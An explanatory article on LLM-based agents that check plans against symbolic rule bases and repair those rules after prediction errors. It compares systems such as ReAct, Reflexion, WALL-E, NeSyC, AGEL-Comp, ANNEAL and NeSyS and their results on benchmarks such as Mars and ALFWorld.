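# Agents that plan with a language model and repair a symbolic world model from their prediction errors

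## How the agent works, from plan to repaired rule

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. An LLM agent is a program that describes a situation to an LLM, receives an action in return, and executes it in a game, a simulated house or a booking system, or on a robot. Since 2024 several research groups have added explicit rules to such agents, stating what actions require and what they change. The agent checks a proposed plan against these rules before acting on it. When an outcome contradicts the agent's prediction, the agent looks for the cause and adds or corrects a rule so that it can catch the same flaw in later plans.

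### Agents that plan with an LLM alone

An LLM-only agent has no such rules. Its LLM chooses each action based on what it learned in training and the text in its current input, which may include notes from earlier attempts.

The standard design is *ReAct*, short for "reason and act" (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022), in which the LLM produces two kinds of text, thoughts and actions. A thought is a sentence or two of reasoning about the task's progress and what to do next, and it changes nothing outside the LLM's input. An action is a command to the environment, which returns an observation. Thoughts, actions and observations accumulate in the input, so the LLM can use all of them at each new step. A few human-written example transcripts in the prompt are enough to teach the LLM this format.

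A ReAct agent can respond to a failure, but it doesn't have to. In question-answering tests, Yao and colleagues often saw the model repeat its previous thoughts and actions and fail to work out a different next step. The agent also loses whatever it does work out at the end of each episode, which is one run through the environment from its starting state to its final state.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) deals with the forgetting by keeping notes on failed attempts. After the agent fails, an LLM reads the transcript and writes a short note on what went wrong and what to try instead. The environment resets, and the agent starts again with the note in its prompt. In household tasks, one version of the agent stopped to reflect when the same action had brought the same response more than three times, or when it had taken more than 30 actions. The memory usually holds only one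 to three notes because the LLMs of 2023 accepted limited input. Shinn and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the LLM's ability to judge its own work and has no formal guarantee of success. The LLM may also ignore a note, and no program can test a plan against it.

In both designs, the LLM has learned from text that describes the world in general, but the agent works in one particular environment that may follow different rules. Lava is deadly in nearly every story about it, but a game designer can make it safe to walk on. A company's booking system may refuse corporate cards on certain dates, and general text would not reveal which ones. *WALL-E* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes this gap between an LLM's common sense and the hard-coded workings of an environment as a primary reason why LLM agents fail. The paper adds that many agents send actions straight to the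 environment without checking them first, so they discover their false beliefs by acting on them.

### World models, rules and surprises

A world model is whatever an agent uses to predict the result of an action in a given state. An LLM can serve as one, since it can be prompted for such predictions. A symbolic world model consists of explicit statements or code that a program can check, and its rules form the rule base. In some systems the rule base is the whole world model, and in others it corrects an LLM's predictions.

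Most rules concern an action's preconditions, which must hold for the action to work, and its effects, which are the changes it makes. To unlock a door, for example, the agent must hold the key (precondition), and afterwards the door is unlocked (effect). An agent missing a precondition will expect an action to succeed when it fails, while an agent missing an effect will be wrong about the state of the world even when the action succeeds.

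The agent learns from transitions, each of which records a state, an action and the resulting state or feedback. Zhou and colleagues write a transition as (sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), where s is a state, a is an action and t is the time step. Before the agent acts, the world model predicts the next state. If the observation differs from the prediction, the agent has a prediction error, also called a surprise. Systems differ in how much of the state they compare, and some check only whether the action succeeded.

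Rules come in several forms. The example below uses a Horn clause, which states that a conclusion holds if all its conditions hold. The conclusion is written first, so `causes_damage(X) :- is_harmful(X)` means "X causes damage if X is harmful", where X is a variable that can stand for anything. A clause with no conditions is a fact.

### The coin beside the fire

In *AGEL-Comp*, Shahid and Rothe (2026) use a short story to explain their agent's whole loop. The agent, also called AGEL-Comp, plays Retro Quest, a two-dimensional role-playing game with goblins, farmers and pumpkins. Shahid and Rothe built the game to test whether an agent can combine things it already knows in new ways.

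The agent's goal is to retrieve a coin that lies next to a fire. A perception module turns the scene into short symbolic facts, such as which objects are at which location. The agent's rule base contains nothing about fire being dangerous. The LLM proposes approaching the fire and then grabbing the coin. The verifier, which checks plans against the rule base before execution, approves this plan because it breaks no rule, and the agent predicts no loss of health.

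The agent walks up to the fire and loses 50 health points before it has even reached for the coin. The world model had predicted no damage, so this is a prediction error, and it triggers learning. The agent goes back through its memory for an occasion when the same action turned out as expected, and asks what was different this time. The difference is the fire. From that the agent derives two clauses and adds them to its rule base:

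```
causes_damage(X) :- is_harmful(X).
is_harmful(fire).
```

On the next attempt, the LLM may well suggest the same plan again, because the repair changed only the rule base. The verifier now infers that approaching the fire will reduce the agent's health, because fire is harmful and harmful things cause damage. It gives the plan a score close to zero and rejects it before the agent takes a step, so the LLM has to propose a safer plan.

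The example ends with the coin still on the ground. The new clauses rule out one way of fetching it but don't provide another, so the LLM still has to find a safe route. The agent also had to make the mistake once, because a verifier can catch only mistakes that the rule base already covers.

The agent gains a rule that applies beyond the event that prompted it. The first clause mentions neither the coin nor this particular fire, so if the agent later learns that thorns are harmful, the single fact `is_harmful(thorns)` will make the verifier reject plans that run into thorns. A Reflexion agent in the same situation would presumably write itself a note to stay away from the fire, and that note might work just as well on the next attempt. But the note would stop helping once newer notes pushed it out of memory, and the LLM might ignore it even before then.

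### An older idea

Programs learned what actions require and change, and repaired that knowledge after failures, long before LLMs. Planning programs have described actions by their preconditions and effects since STRIPS in 1971. Carbonell and Gil (1990), in *Learning by Experimentation*, gave the planner PRODIGY a method for adding preconditions or effects when an action's observed consequences differed from the expected ones. If several explanations fitted the facts, the system generated experiments to decide between them. Gil (1994), in *Learning by Experimentation*, developed the approach into a system called EXPO, which could start with up to half of its domain knowledge missing. According to *A Review on Learning Planning Action Models for Socio-Communicative HRI* (2018), EXPO monitored its plans for differences between predicted and observed states, formed specific hypotheses about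 the fault, and tested each one that survived with an experiment. EXPO thus did most of what the agent in the coin example does, about three decades earlier. A later system, ARMS, learned preconditions and effects from example plans by treating the task as a large constraint puzzle. The new component is the LLM, which supplies much ready-made knowledge about ordinary actions. Zhou and colleagues argue that a world model made only of rules is hard to build for a complex environment because it would need so many of them, whereas a few rules on top of an LLM can suffice.

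### What each system repairs

WALL-E, which appeared in October 2024, uses the LLM itself as the world model and repairs the LLM's predictions with a small set of rules. In Zhou and colleagues' example from the building game Minecraft, a plan fails because the agent mines with a stone pickaxe. The agent learns that mining fails when the tool does not suit the material, and it switches to an iron pickaxe. In April 2025, *WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the design with a graph of which items require or consume which others and a running map of where the agent has seen things, which helps when they are out of view.

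NeSyC (Choi, Park and colleagues, March 2025) repairs general rules about preconditions and effects as an agent moves between environments. In the paper's example, a robot tries and fails to grasp an oversized drawer by its broad front surface. The agent then revises its rules against all the successes and failures it has stored. NeSyC also divides the work differently from AGEL-Comp. The LLM translates observations into symbols and suggests rules, and a logic program uses both to compute the plan.

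AGEL-Comp dates from April 2026 and adds Horn clauses to its rule base, as in the coin example. *ANNEAL* (Hakim, Guo and colleagues, 2026) followed a month later and describes an agent that does office work such as booking travel, processing online orders and handling IT requests. The agent repairs its planner's operators, which are formal descriptions of actions with their preconditions and effects. It can also repair the schemas that define how it calls outside software. When a hotel booking fails because it violates a policy, ANNEAL identifies the operator responsible, adds the missing precondition and plans again. Hakim and colleagues aim to fix recurring failures. They say ReAct and Reflexion often recover within an episode but leave the faulty procedure unchanged, so the next task runs into the same fault.

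*OntoAct* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, October 2026) fits the pattern least well because its rules stay fixed during the task. An LLM extracts these general rules from existing records, such as a factory's maintenance logs, before the agent starts to act. During the task, the agent instead revises its hypotheses about the present situation, such as which machine is faulty. A new reading or an unsuccessful repair can refute a hypothesis. The verifier allows an action that depends on a diagnosis, such as a repair, only after the relevant hypothesis is confirmed.

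### IfR, which keeps its rules as plain text

*Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that learns general rules but never turns them into logic or code, using a method called induction from reflection (IfR). One part of the agent divides a task into subgoals and another chooses the actions for each. Whenever a subgoal succeeds, fails or runs out of time, the LLM reviews the recorded steps and writes sentences describing what the game's rules might be. These go into a rule library, which the agent consults when it picks its next task, makes a plan or selects an action.

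IfR is still an LLM-only agent, because no program checks its plans against the library. It is the most informative comparison for the systems above because it also learns general rules from experience. An agent with a verifier may beat ReAct because of the verifier, or only because it learned from experience and ReAct didn't. The second explanation is much weaker if the agent beats IfR. Lee and colleagues made the comparison closer by giving IfR the same records as OntoAct, WALL-E and NeSyC. The agents still differ in other ways, such as how they break up a task, so a gap between them doesn't measure the effect of checking alone.

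### Mars and ALFWorld

Two test environments recur in this research. Tang and colleagues released one of them, Mars, with IfR. It is a survival game whose mechanics contradict common sense. Mars modifies Crafter, a game in which a player on a 64-by-64 grid gathers materials, makes tools, eats, drinks and fends off zombies. The agent sees only a 7-by-9 window of the map and chooses among 17 actions. It can unlock 22 achievements, from collecting wood to collecting a diamond.

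Mars alters three aspects of this game. Changes to terrain affect where things occur and what walking on them does, so trees may grow beside sand and lava may be harmless. Changes to survival settings affect creatures and food, so cows can turn hostile and eating a zombie can restore health. Changes to task dependencies affect what the agent gets from mining and what it needs for building. In one world, mining stone yields diamonds and building a table takes two of them. The designers added no new objects and used a search program to confirm that every achievement remains reachable. Their tests cover the original game and seven altered worlds, each with one, two or all three kinds of change.

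Results on Mars come as two numbers. Reward is one point per achievement unlocked, plus or minus 0.1 for each point of health gained or lost. Score combines the success rates s₁ to s₂₂ of the achievements as

S = exp( (1/22) · Σ ln(1 + sᵢ) ) − 1,

with the rates in per cent. The logarithm favours hard achievements: going from 1% to 10% on a rare one raises the score far more than going from 81% to 90% on a common one.

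In Mars, an LLM's prior knowledge is often a handicap, so the game is a good test of whether an agent learns from what it observes. It is a less demanding test of perception, because Tang and colleagues gave their LLM agents a text description with the coordinates of objects and a list of the agent's possessions, so the agents did not have to identify objects from images.

*ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) turns household chores from a three-dimensional simulator into text. There are six types of task: put an object somewhere, put two objects somewhere, examine an object under a light, and clean, heat or cool an object before putting it in its place. The agent types commands such as "put mug 1 on desk 2" and reads a sentence in return. The usual test has 134 tasks in rooms that are not in the training set.

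When a command fails, the agent reads only "Nothing happens", so it learns that something was missing but not what. Shridhar and colleagues observed that an agent with no randomness in its choices tends to keep repeating the failed command. Shinn and colleagues found that ReAct agents often believed they were holding an object they had never picked up, and then carried on for many steps. A precondition rule is well suited to catching that error because a program can check whether the agent has the object.

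ALFWorld also suits rule learners because its designers defined each text game in PDDL, a standard language for stating the preconditions and effects of actions. A correct and compact set of rules therefore exists for the agent to find, which may not be true of a real kitchen. Common sense also mostly holds in ALFWorld, where fridges cool things and sinks clean them, so an LLM-only agent starts with an advantage that it lacks in Mars. WALL-E 2.0 and OntoAct report tests in both environments, while the first WALL-E and NeSyC report tests in ALFWorld but not Mars. Lee and colleagues later ran NeSyC on Mars to compare it with OntoAct. Shahid and Rothe tested AGEL-Comp only in Retro Quest, and Hakim and colleagues tested ANNEAL only on office tasks, so no shared test ranks all of these systems.

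## What the rule base contains and how observations become symbols

The agent in the coin example stored what it learned as two Horn clauses. Other systems use planning operators, Python functions, logic programs with negation, or patterns over typed objects to store the same kind of knowledge. These forms differ in what they can express and in what happens when the agent has missed or misread something.

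### Ways of writing a rule

AGEL-Comp keeps its clauses in what Shahid and Rothe call a Causal Program Graph. Its nodes are concepts such as `fire` and statements such as `is_harmful(X)`. Each clause is a hyperedge, an arrow that can start from several nodes at once and ends at a single one. An illustrative clause about doors would run from three conditions to one conclusion:

```
can_open(D) :- door(D), at(agent, D), holding(agent, key).
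```

A program can follow the arrows to find every conclusion that depends on a given condition, which helps when the agent revises a rule. But Horn clauses are awkward for exceptions, because they have no "not" and a new clause can only add conclusions. If the agent finds that a painted fire does no harm, it has to withdraw or rewrite an existing clause.

ANNEAL's operators gather what a planner needs to know about an action in one place: its parameters (the things it involves), preconditions, effects and cost. An operator for booking a hotel might look like this:

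```
book_hotel(traveller, hotel, dates)
  preconditions:  available(hotel, dates), within_policy(traveller, hotel)
  effects:        booked(traveller, hotel, dates)
  cost:           1
```

The policy condition is the kind of precondition that ANNEAL adds after a failed booking. A planner can chain operators by matching the effects of one to the preconditions of the next, and it can use the costs to pick the lowest-cost plan that works. It can't do this with the two clauses about fire alone, because they describe a danger but no way to reach the coin.

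WALL-E 2.0 writes its rules as Python functions. An LLM first states a rule in English and then translates it into code. Each function takes the current state and a proposed action, and returns a feedback message, a success flag and a suggestion. In shortened form, the rule that crafting requires a nearby table is:

```
def make_needs_table(state, action):
    if action["name"] == "make" and "table" not in state["near_objects"]:
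        return "No table nearby.", False, "Walk to a table first."
    return "", True, ""
```

The flag is also True when the rule is irrelevant to the action, so if every function returns True, this means only that no rule predicts a failure.

Zhou and colleagues argue that code makes planning verifiable with formal guarantees, but their own examples weaken the claim. Two of the nine functions they print for Mars call an LLM while running. One uses it to look up which materials a tool requires, and in a Mars world with altered recipes the LLM may well give the ordinary recipe. Translating the English rules into Python can also introduce errors. Under one English rule, placing an item fails if the player lacks the required materials, but the Python version checks whether the player already carries the item. Players in Mars build a table on the spot and never carry one, so the function as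 printed would reject every attempt to place a table.

The functions can also use WALL-E 2.0's knowledge graph, which records requirements, and its scene graph, which records where things are. A link in the knowledge graph might be "table consumes 2 wood" or "wooden sword requires table". In Mars, the agent earned an average reward of 5.1 with action rules alone, 4.4 with the graphs alone and 6.7 with both. This comparison put the graphs at a disadvantage, because without action rules the LLM received them only as text in its prompt.

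NeSyC uses answer-set programming, a form of logic programming in which conditions can include "not". An illustrative rule for picking things up would be:

```
can_take(X) :- at(agent, L), at(X, L), not hand_full.
```

Here "not" means that the program has no evidence for the statement, an approach called negation as failure. This makes exceptions easy to write, because a rule can hold by default until the program has a contrary fact. A rule with conditions but no conclusion is a constraint, which rules out any plan that meets all its conditions at once.

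OntoAct separates particular facts from general patterns. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with two invented factory documents. A handover note explains that a storage unit supplies a machine, and a maintenance record describes how the machine stopped when the storage ran empty. From these the agent keeps one typed assertion and one conditional axiom:

```
assertion:  feeds(storage_1, machine_1)

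axiom:      symptom    machine m has stopped
            cause      storage s has run out
            relation   feeds(s, m)
            readings   stock(s) = 0, inflow(s) = 0
            repair     refill(s)
```

The assertion holds only for the two units it names, while the axiom applies to any storage unit and machine in the same relation, so the agent can reuse it when a different machine stops. The types let a program reject malformed proposals, such as one that puts a machine where the schema requires a storage unit. Each axiom links to the records behind it, so a person can look up why the agent holds it.

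### Correcting an LLM or replacing it

WALL-E corrects its LLM with very few rules. The paper lists nine for Mars and twelve for ALFWorld. When a rule and the LLM disagree, the rule's output replaces the LLM's prediction. The approach needs an LLM that is already right about most actions and enough experience to show where it is wrong. It fails when the LLM is wrong and no rule covers the case, because the agent has no sign of the error.

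WALL-E's rules also predict only whether an action will succeed, not the full state that follows. Zhou and colleagues reason that the rest can be worked out, since an agent that succeeds in building a table has one more table and less wood. Predicting only success keeps weather and wandering animals from counting as prediction errors. But the rules alone cannot simulate a long plan, and in the experiments the agent checked one action at a time.

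WorldCoder (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024), from a different group than the one behind Mars, replaces the LLM's predictions altogether. The LLM writes a Python program that computes the next state and the reward, and keeps revising it until it agrees with the recorded transitions. A fragment might read:

```
def transition(state, action):
    if action == "pick up" and state.agent.position == state.key.position:
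        state.agent.carrying = "key"
    return state
```

A planner can run such a program thousands of times without calling the LLM. In grid games and household tasks, WorldCoder needed fewer interactions with the environment than deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network by trial and error. It also needed less LLM computation than ReAct-style agents. But it requires the state to be a list of objects with attributes, and the same action in the same state must always have the same result.

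Since the program has no LLM to fall back on, any gap in it becomes a false prediction. The fragment above predicts that nothing happens when the agent opens a door, because no line mentions doors. Small errors also add up over a long plan. If the program predicts 99% of steps correctly and its errors are independent, it predicts every step of a 20-step plan correctly only about 82% of the time.

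*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) presents OneLife, which breaks the program into many small laws. Each law has a precondition and an effect, and contributes to a prediction only when its precondition holds, so a law about zombies is not used when none are nearby. The laws predict probabilities instead of a single outcome, which lets the model represent creatures that move at random. The agent learns from a single run through a hostile world, with no human guidance.

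In Khan and colleagues' tests on a version of Crafter, the game that Mars modifies, OneLife beat a strong baseline in 16 of 23 scenarios. This result only partly weakens Zhou and colleagues' objection to models made only of rules, because this version of Crafter supplies a structured list of objects and their attributes, and OneLife did not outperform the baseline in the other seven scenarios.

### Hard rules and weighted rules

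A hard rule determines the prediction regardless of the LLM's confidence. This works for a locked door, which never opens without the key, but not for actions that only sometimes fail. In Mars, for example, gathering materials at night sometimes works but often fails because hostile creatures attack. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that WALL-E 2.0 cannot represent such an action and typically treats it as one that fails.

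A weighted rule shifts a prediction without dictating it. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Synergy for World Modeling*, present a system of this kind called NeSyS; two of them also worked on WALL-E. An LLM assigns a probability pᵢ to each candidate next state i. Each rule j is a Python function that gives the candidate a score eᵢⱼ, normally between −1 and 1, or 0 if the rule doesn't apply. The system multiplies each score by the rule's weight wⱼ, adds up the results and adjusts the LLM's probability:

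Eᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ eᵢⱼ

p̃ᵢ = pᵢ · exp(γEᵢ)

γ = 1 + ln(p_max) − ln(p_min)

Here p_max and p_min are the highest and lowest probabilities the LLM gave to any candidate. The candidate with the largest p̃ᵢ becomes the prediction.

Suppose an agent tries to craft a pickaxe with no table nearby. The LLM gives 0.8 to "a pickaxe appears" and 0.2 to "nothing changes", so γ = 1 + ln 4 ≈ 2.39. One rule applies, and it scores the first candidate −1 and the second 0. With a weight of 1, the first candidate falls to 0.8 × exp(−2.39) ≈ 0.07 and the prediction switches to "nothing changes". With a weight of 0.5, it falls only to about 0.24, which is still above 0.2, so the prediction stays the same.

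The factor γ grows with the LLM's confidence, so a total penalty of 1 puts a candidate below every candidate the rules don't penalize, however confident the LLM was. When Zhao and colleagues fixed γ at 1, accuracy on WebShop fell from about 92% to just over 60%, because the rules could no longer override the LLM when it was confident and wrong.

Zhao and colleagues tested NeSyS on ScienceWorld, a set of elementary science tasks in text; WebShop, a simulated shopping site; and PlanCraft, which covers crafting in Minecraft. The system had to choose the correct next state from several options. It used two small LLMs, with 1 billion and 4 billion parameters. A larger model, GPT-5-mini, wrote the rules beforehand. The comparison model was the same small LLM, fine-tuned (trained further) on all the recorded transitions. NeSyS fine-tuned its own LLM on only 35% to 60% of them, prioritizing those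 that few or no rules covered.

| Environment | LLM | Fine-tuned LLM alone | Rules alone | NeSyS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld | 1B | 64.4% | 54.7% | 68.3% |
| ScienceWorld | 4B | 68.3% | 58.4% | 71.0% |
| WebShop | 1B | 47.5% | 91.5% | 92.2% |
| WebShop | 4B | 47.3% | 90.8% | 92.6% |
| PlanCraft | 1B | 80.5% | 81.2% | 87.7% |
| PlanCraft | 4B | 90.1% | 77.0% | 88.4% |

Combining the LLM with the rules helps most where the two make different mistakes, as with the smaller LLM on PlanCraft. On WebShop, nearly all of the benefit comes from the rules. With the larger LLM on PlanCraft, ordinary fine-tuning was slightly better than the combination.

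Choosing the right next state is also a different task from acting well. In the one test with an acting agent, rule-guided predictions raised the average WebShop reward from 0.276 to 0.328 over 100 sessions. The same lookahead without rules did not improve the reward.

Zhao and colleagues also built a version that passes the functions' output to the LLM as text, as WALL-E 2.0 does. Averaged over the three environments, this version reached 49.0% with the smaller LLM and 56.5% with the larger, while NeSyS reached 82.7% and 83.7%. They suggest that small models tend to ignore rules in their prompts. WALL-E 2.0 used GPT-4 in Mars, so the gap may be much smaller with a strong LLM.

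These results provide little evidence about whether making the penalty soft helps. Zhao and colleagues tried a hard version that discards any candidate whose total rule score falls too far below the best one, and its accuracy was almost the same, at 82.3% and 83.6%. The three environments mostly follow fixed rules, so there are few cases where a soft penalty would help.

The case for weights is stronger when outcomes are random. Suppose gathering at night works 30% of the time. A hard rule against it stops the agent from ever taking the risk, even when it badly needs the wood. Without a rule, the agent expects gathering to work as often at night as by day. If the LLM estimates an 80% chance of success, as in the pickaxe example, a weight of about 0.94 would lower the estimate to 30%, and a planner could balance that chance against the danger.

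The weights in NeSyS measure how far to trust a rule, not how likely an outcome is. Zhao and colleagues tune them to raise the share of correct choices, and the system outputs only the top candidate, so an outcome with a 30% chance would rarely appear as its prediction. OneLife is closer to what a random world requires, since it fits its laws to how often each outcome occurred.

AGEL-Comp also produces graded scores, but they reflect how well symbols match, not how often a rule's prediction comes true. Its verifier represents every symbol as a list of numbers and matches symbols by similarity, so a rule that `fire` burns the agent can partly apply to `flame`.

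### From observations to facts

A program can apply `is_harmful(fire)` only once it has the information that there is a fire. Grounding supplies that information. First, someone chooses the vocabulary, meaning the types of object and the predicates (properties and relations) that rules may mention. Then, at every step, the agent determines which statements in that vocabulary are true. People do much of this work in advance.

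| System | What people supply | How observations become facts |
|---|---|---|
| AGEL-Comp | Basic facts and general logical rules | The game sends images and a structured list of nearby entities and their states |
| WALL-E 2.0 | The format of the state | Mars sends a structured record; hand-written scripts convert ALFWorld's text |
| NeSyC | Prompts with worked translations | An LLM translates observations and instructions into logical statements |
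| OntoAct | A schema of types, relations, readings and rule forms | A fixed procedure for each environment fills in the schema |
| NeSyS | The text format of states and actions | Each rule inspects the text itself, for example for a keyword |

OntoAct depends on people most explicitly. In ALFWorld, its rules can use only five predicates: whether the agent is at the target, whether it holds the object, whether its hands are empty, whether the object is at the target, and whether the target is open. Lee and colleagues chose these before learning began and name learning the schema as future work. A narrow vocabulary makes rules much easier to find, but the rules can never include a cause outside it.

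It is harder to tell where AGEL-Comp's vocabulary comes from. In the coin story, the agent learns `is_harmful(fire)` from its injury. Elsewhere, Shahid and Rothe list the same fact as background knowledge that the agent already has when it forms the general rule. If the fact is given, the agent only has to learn that harmful things cause damage, which is a much smaller discovery.

Facts are easier to extract from text. In ALFWorld, WALL-E 2.0's scripts turn the game's sentences into a record of which locations are reachable, which items have been seen in each, what the agent is holding and where it is. Scripts are reliable as long as the game uses its stock phrases. NeSyC's LLM parser can handle more varied wording, but it can also misread a sentence.

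When the observations are images, a vision model first has to identify the objects and estimate their positions. Another step then turns these estimates into statements such as `near(agent, table)`, usually by applying a cut-off distance, and both steps add errors.

Zhou and colleagues cite other research in which agents had to read ALFWorld's images. Four general vision-language models completed between 4% and 22% of tasks, and an agent trained specifically for ALFWorld completed 82%. WALL-E 2.0, which reads text, completed 98%. These agents differ in too many ways for the gap to measure perception alone. Still, AGEL-Comp's list of entities and WALL-E 2.0's structured records spare those agents much of the difficulty a robot would face. Shahid and Rothe name reliable grounding under noisy or partial perception as a challenge for real-world use.

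A single false fact can make a sound rule give the wrong answer. One of WALL-E 2.0's rules for ALFWorld rejects a trip to any place that the agent has already explored without finding the object it needs. Suppose the agent looked into cabinet 3, but the script failed to register the mug inside. The scene graph would list the cabinet as explored and without a mug, so the rule would reject a return to the one place where the mug is. The agent might then spend the rest of the episode searching everywhere else.

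Rules with more conditions are more exposed to perception errors. If the agent reads each fact correctly 98% of the time and the errors are independent, it reads all the facts for a five-condition rule correctly only about 90% of the time. The agent may also mistake a perception error for a faulty rule and change a rule that was correct.

The systems handle missing facts differently. NeSyC uses negation as failure, which treats a statement as false when the program has no evidence for it. If NeSyC's parser overlooks the cup in the agent's hand, `not hand_full` holds in the rule above and the program concludes that the agent can pick up something else. OntoAct instead marks each condition as supported, contradicted or unknown. In the factory example, a storage unit may be empty while nobody has checked whether new material is arriving. The explanation is then neither confirmed nor ruled out,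 and the agent can inspect the supply before it attempts a repair.

Lee and colleagues tested how much missing facts can matter by rebuilding NeSyC and running it on ALFWorld's 134 test tasks, where the agent usually starts without the target object's location. NeSyC solved none of them. The planner had no location for the object and so found no plan, and all 6,566 steps the agent took were idle. When they gave it the location of every object at the start and what it was holding, it solved 35. The same information raised WALL-E from 129 to 133 tasks and OntoAct from 132 to 134.

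NeSyC's original results on ALFWorld were much better, so the rebuilt version may have weaknesses of its own. Its failure still illustrates a limit of planners that need a complete chain of facts from start to goal. They cannot begin while a fact is missing, whereas an LLM that proposes one action at a time can open a cabinet to see what is inside.

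## Detecting a surprise and finding its cause

Once an agent has turned its observations into facts, it can compare them with what it predicted. The systems compare different things, so an event that triggers learning in one agent can go undetected by another. After a surprise, the agent has to work out which fact, or which step of its plan, was responsible.

### What counts as a surprise

After every action, AGEL-Comp compares the game's feedback, such as a loss of 10 health points, with the feedback its verifier predicted, and treats any difference as a prediction error. The clauses in Shahid and Rothe's example contain no amounts, so they can predict that the agent will lose health but not how much.

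WALL-E 2.0 checks only whether it correctly predicted that an action would succeed or fail. It sorts its recorded transitions by whether that prediction was correct, so an unexpected success counts as an error just as an unexpected failure does. The agent can propose rules before it makes an error. According to Zhou and colleagues, the LLM infers rules from all the recent transitions, and the agent uses the wrong predictions to help decide which rules to keep.

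NeSyC and ANNEAL react to failed actions. Their planners choose an action only when its known preconditions hold, so they implicitly predict success every time. ANNEAL's main loop starts a repair only if the program that executes the action returns "failure".

The agent in the coin example lost 50 health points as it approached the fire. It did reach the fire, so by the usual meaning of success the action worked, and only one of the four tests would register a surprise:

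| System | What starts learning or counts as an error | Reaching the fire and losing 50 health |
|---|---|---|
| AGEL-Comp | Feedback differs from the prediction | Surprise |
| WALL-E 2.0 | Success or failure differs from the prediction | No surprise |
| NeSyC | An action fails | No surprise |
| ANNEAL | The executor returns "failure" | No surprise |

The same gap exists in office work. Suppose a payment service charges a customer twice and reports success. ANNEAL can correct an operator's stated effects, but nothing here would trigger a check of the payment operator. The error might appear only later, when the card reaches its limit and a different operator fails.

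A binary test also misses harmless surprises. In one of the Mars worlds, mining stone yields diamonds. An agent that expects stone would count the action as a predicted success, even though it was wrong about the next state. The LLM may still notice the diamonds when it reviews the transitions, but the error test doesn't flag them.

Comparing the whole state would catch all of these cases but bring back the false alarms from weather and wandering animals. AGEL-Comp's test lies in between, and what it catches depends on the game's feedback. If the agent knocked over a farmer's fence and the feedback covered only health, AGEL-Comp would miss the damage too.

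### Minimal Contrastive Search

Shahid and Rothe's method for finding a cause is called Minimal Contrastive Search. It compares the failure with a success that was almost identical:

1. The agent records the facts that held when it took the action that led to the surprise.
2. It searches its memory for an episode in which it took the same action, or an equivalent one, and got the feedback it expected this time.
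3. It subtracts the facts of that success from the facts of the failure.
4. If exactly one fact remains, the agent treats it as the most probable cause. Otherwise it learns nothing from the event.

The difference is ΔS = C_fail − C_success, where each C is a set of facts. The search succeeds only if ΔS has exactly one member.

Suppose the agent grabs a coin that lies in a fire and loses health. It once grabbed a coin at the same spot without harm, before there was a fire. The facts of the failure below are Shahid and Rothe's own, and the earlier success is added for illustration:

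```
failure:     at(agent, loc1), is(coin, loc1), is(fire, loc1)
success:     at(agent, loc1), is(coin, loc1)
difference:  is(fire, loc1)
```

One fact remains, so the agent forms the hypothesis `causes_damage(fire)`, which a separate step then generalizes into a rule.

The LLM has no part in this search because Shahid and Rothe wanted to keep its background knowledge from influencing the choice of cause. An LLM would immediately and correctly identify the fire as the cause here, but in a Mars world with harmless lava, the same background knowledge would lead it to wrongly attribute an injury to the lava.

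### Where the search fails

The example above differs from Shahid and Rothe's version, in which the agent loses health when it performs `approach(fire)`, before it tries to grab anything. The agent can't have approached the fire when there was no fire, so every stored episode of that action includes one, and the subtraction removes the fire from the possible causes. If fires always burn, there is also no harmless episode to find. The method therefore can't produce the result in their version unless the agent treats `approach(fire)` as equivalent to some other action, such as walking to `loc1`. Shahid and Rothe allow equivalent actions, but the result then depends heavily on how the agent decides which actions are equivalent.

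An agent may also find no match because the situation is new to it, or because its memory holds only a fixed number of recent experiences and a useful success has dropped out. In either case the agent learns nothing and can burn itself again.

Even a good match fails if anything else has changed. If a sheep is standing beside the fire this time, two facts remain and learning stops. If a scene has 10 irrelevant facts, and each independently has a 10% chance of being true now but not in the earlier episode, the chance that none of them differs in this way is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. With 30 such facts it is about 4%.

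Place names cause a similar problem. If the harmless grab happened at `loc2`, none of its facts match those of the failure at `loc1`, so all three remain in the difference. The agent would have to recognize that the two places play the same role before subtracting.

The subtraction also finds only facts that were present in the failure and absent from the success, such as a fire, but many failures happen because something is missing. When the agent fails to open a door because it has no key, `holding(agent, key)` appears only in the success, so the difference is empty. The search can find this cause only if the agent also records absences, with a fact such as `hands_empty(agent)`.

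The strictness prevents some false rules. An agent that treated every remaining fact as a cause would learn that sheep cause damage. AGEL-Comp's rule base still grew as the agent played, so either the search sometimes found a suitable pair or the program is less strict than its description.

An agent with two possible causes for a surprise could also test them by approaching the sheep when it is far from the fire. PRODIGY ran such experiments in 1990, but Minimal Contrastive Search searches only what the agent has already done.

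### Which operator is at fault

ANNEAL starts with a broader question, namely which of its operators needs repair. After a failure it gives every operator a responsibility score. Hakim and colleagues define the score only up to a constant factor; scaled so that the scores add up to 1, it is

r(o | τ) = exp(w · φ(τ, o)) / Σₖ exp(w · φ(τ, oₖ))

Here o is the suspected operator and τ is the failure trace, which contains the states and actions so far, the operator that was running and the error. The list φ(τ, o) contains measurements that connect the two: how the symbolic state changed, how closely the operator matches the log of calls to outside software, and how confident the agent is in its parsing. The agent multiplies each measurement by its weight in w, adds up the results and applies the exponential function, which makes every score positive and widens the gaps between them. If three operators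 had weighted sums of 3, 1 and 0, their scores, scaled to sum to 1, would be about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The agent then repairs the operator with the highest score.

In Hakim and colleagues' hotel example, the booking service rejects the booking because it blocks corporate cards on the dates the user wants. The hotel-booking operator scores 0.92, the highest of 12 operators, because the state changes and the software log both point to it. An LLM then receives the operator's definition, the relevant facts and the error message, and proposes the missing precondition.

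The scores measure how strongly an operator is associated with a failure, which may not reveal the cause. If an earlier step chose the corporate card, that step might be at fault, even though the refusal came during the booking. Adding a precondition to the booking operator still works in this example because the planner then picks another card. In the double-charge example, the evidence would point to the operator that ran into the card limit, and repairing that operator would leave the faulty payment step unchanged.

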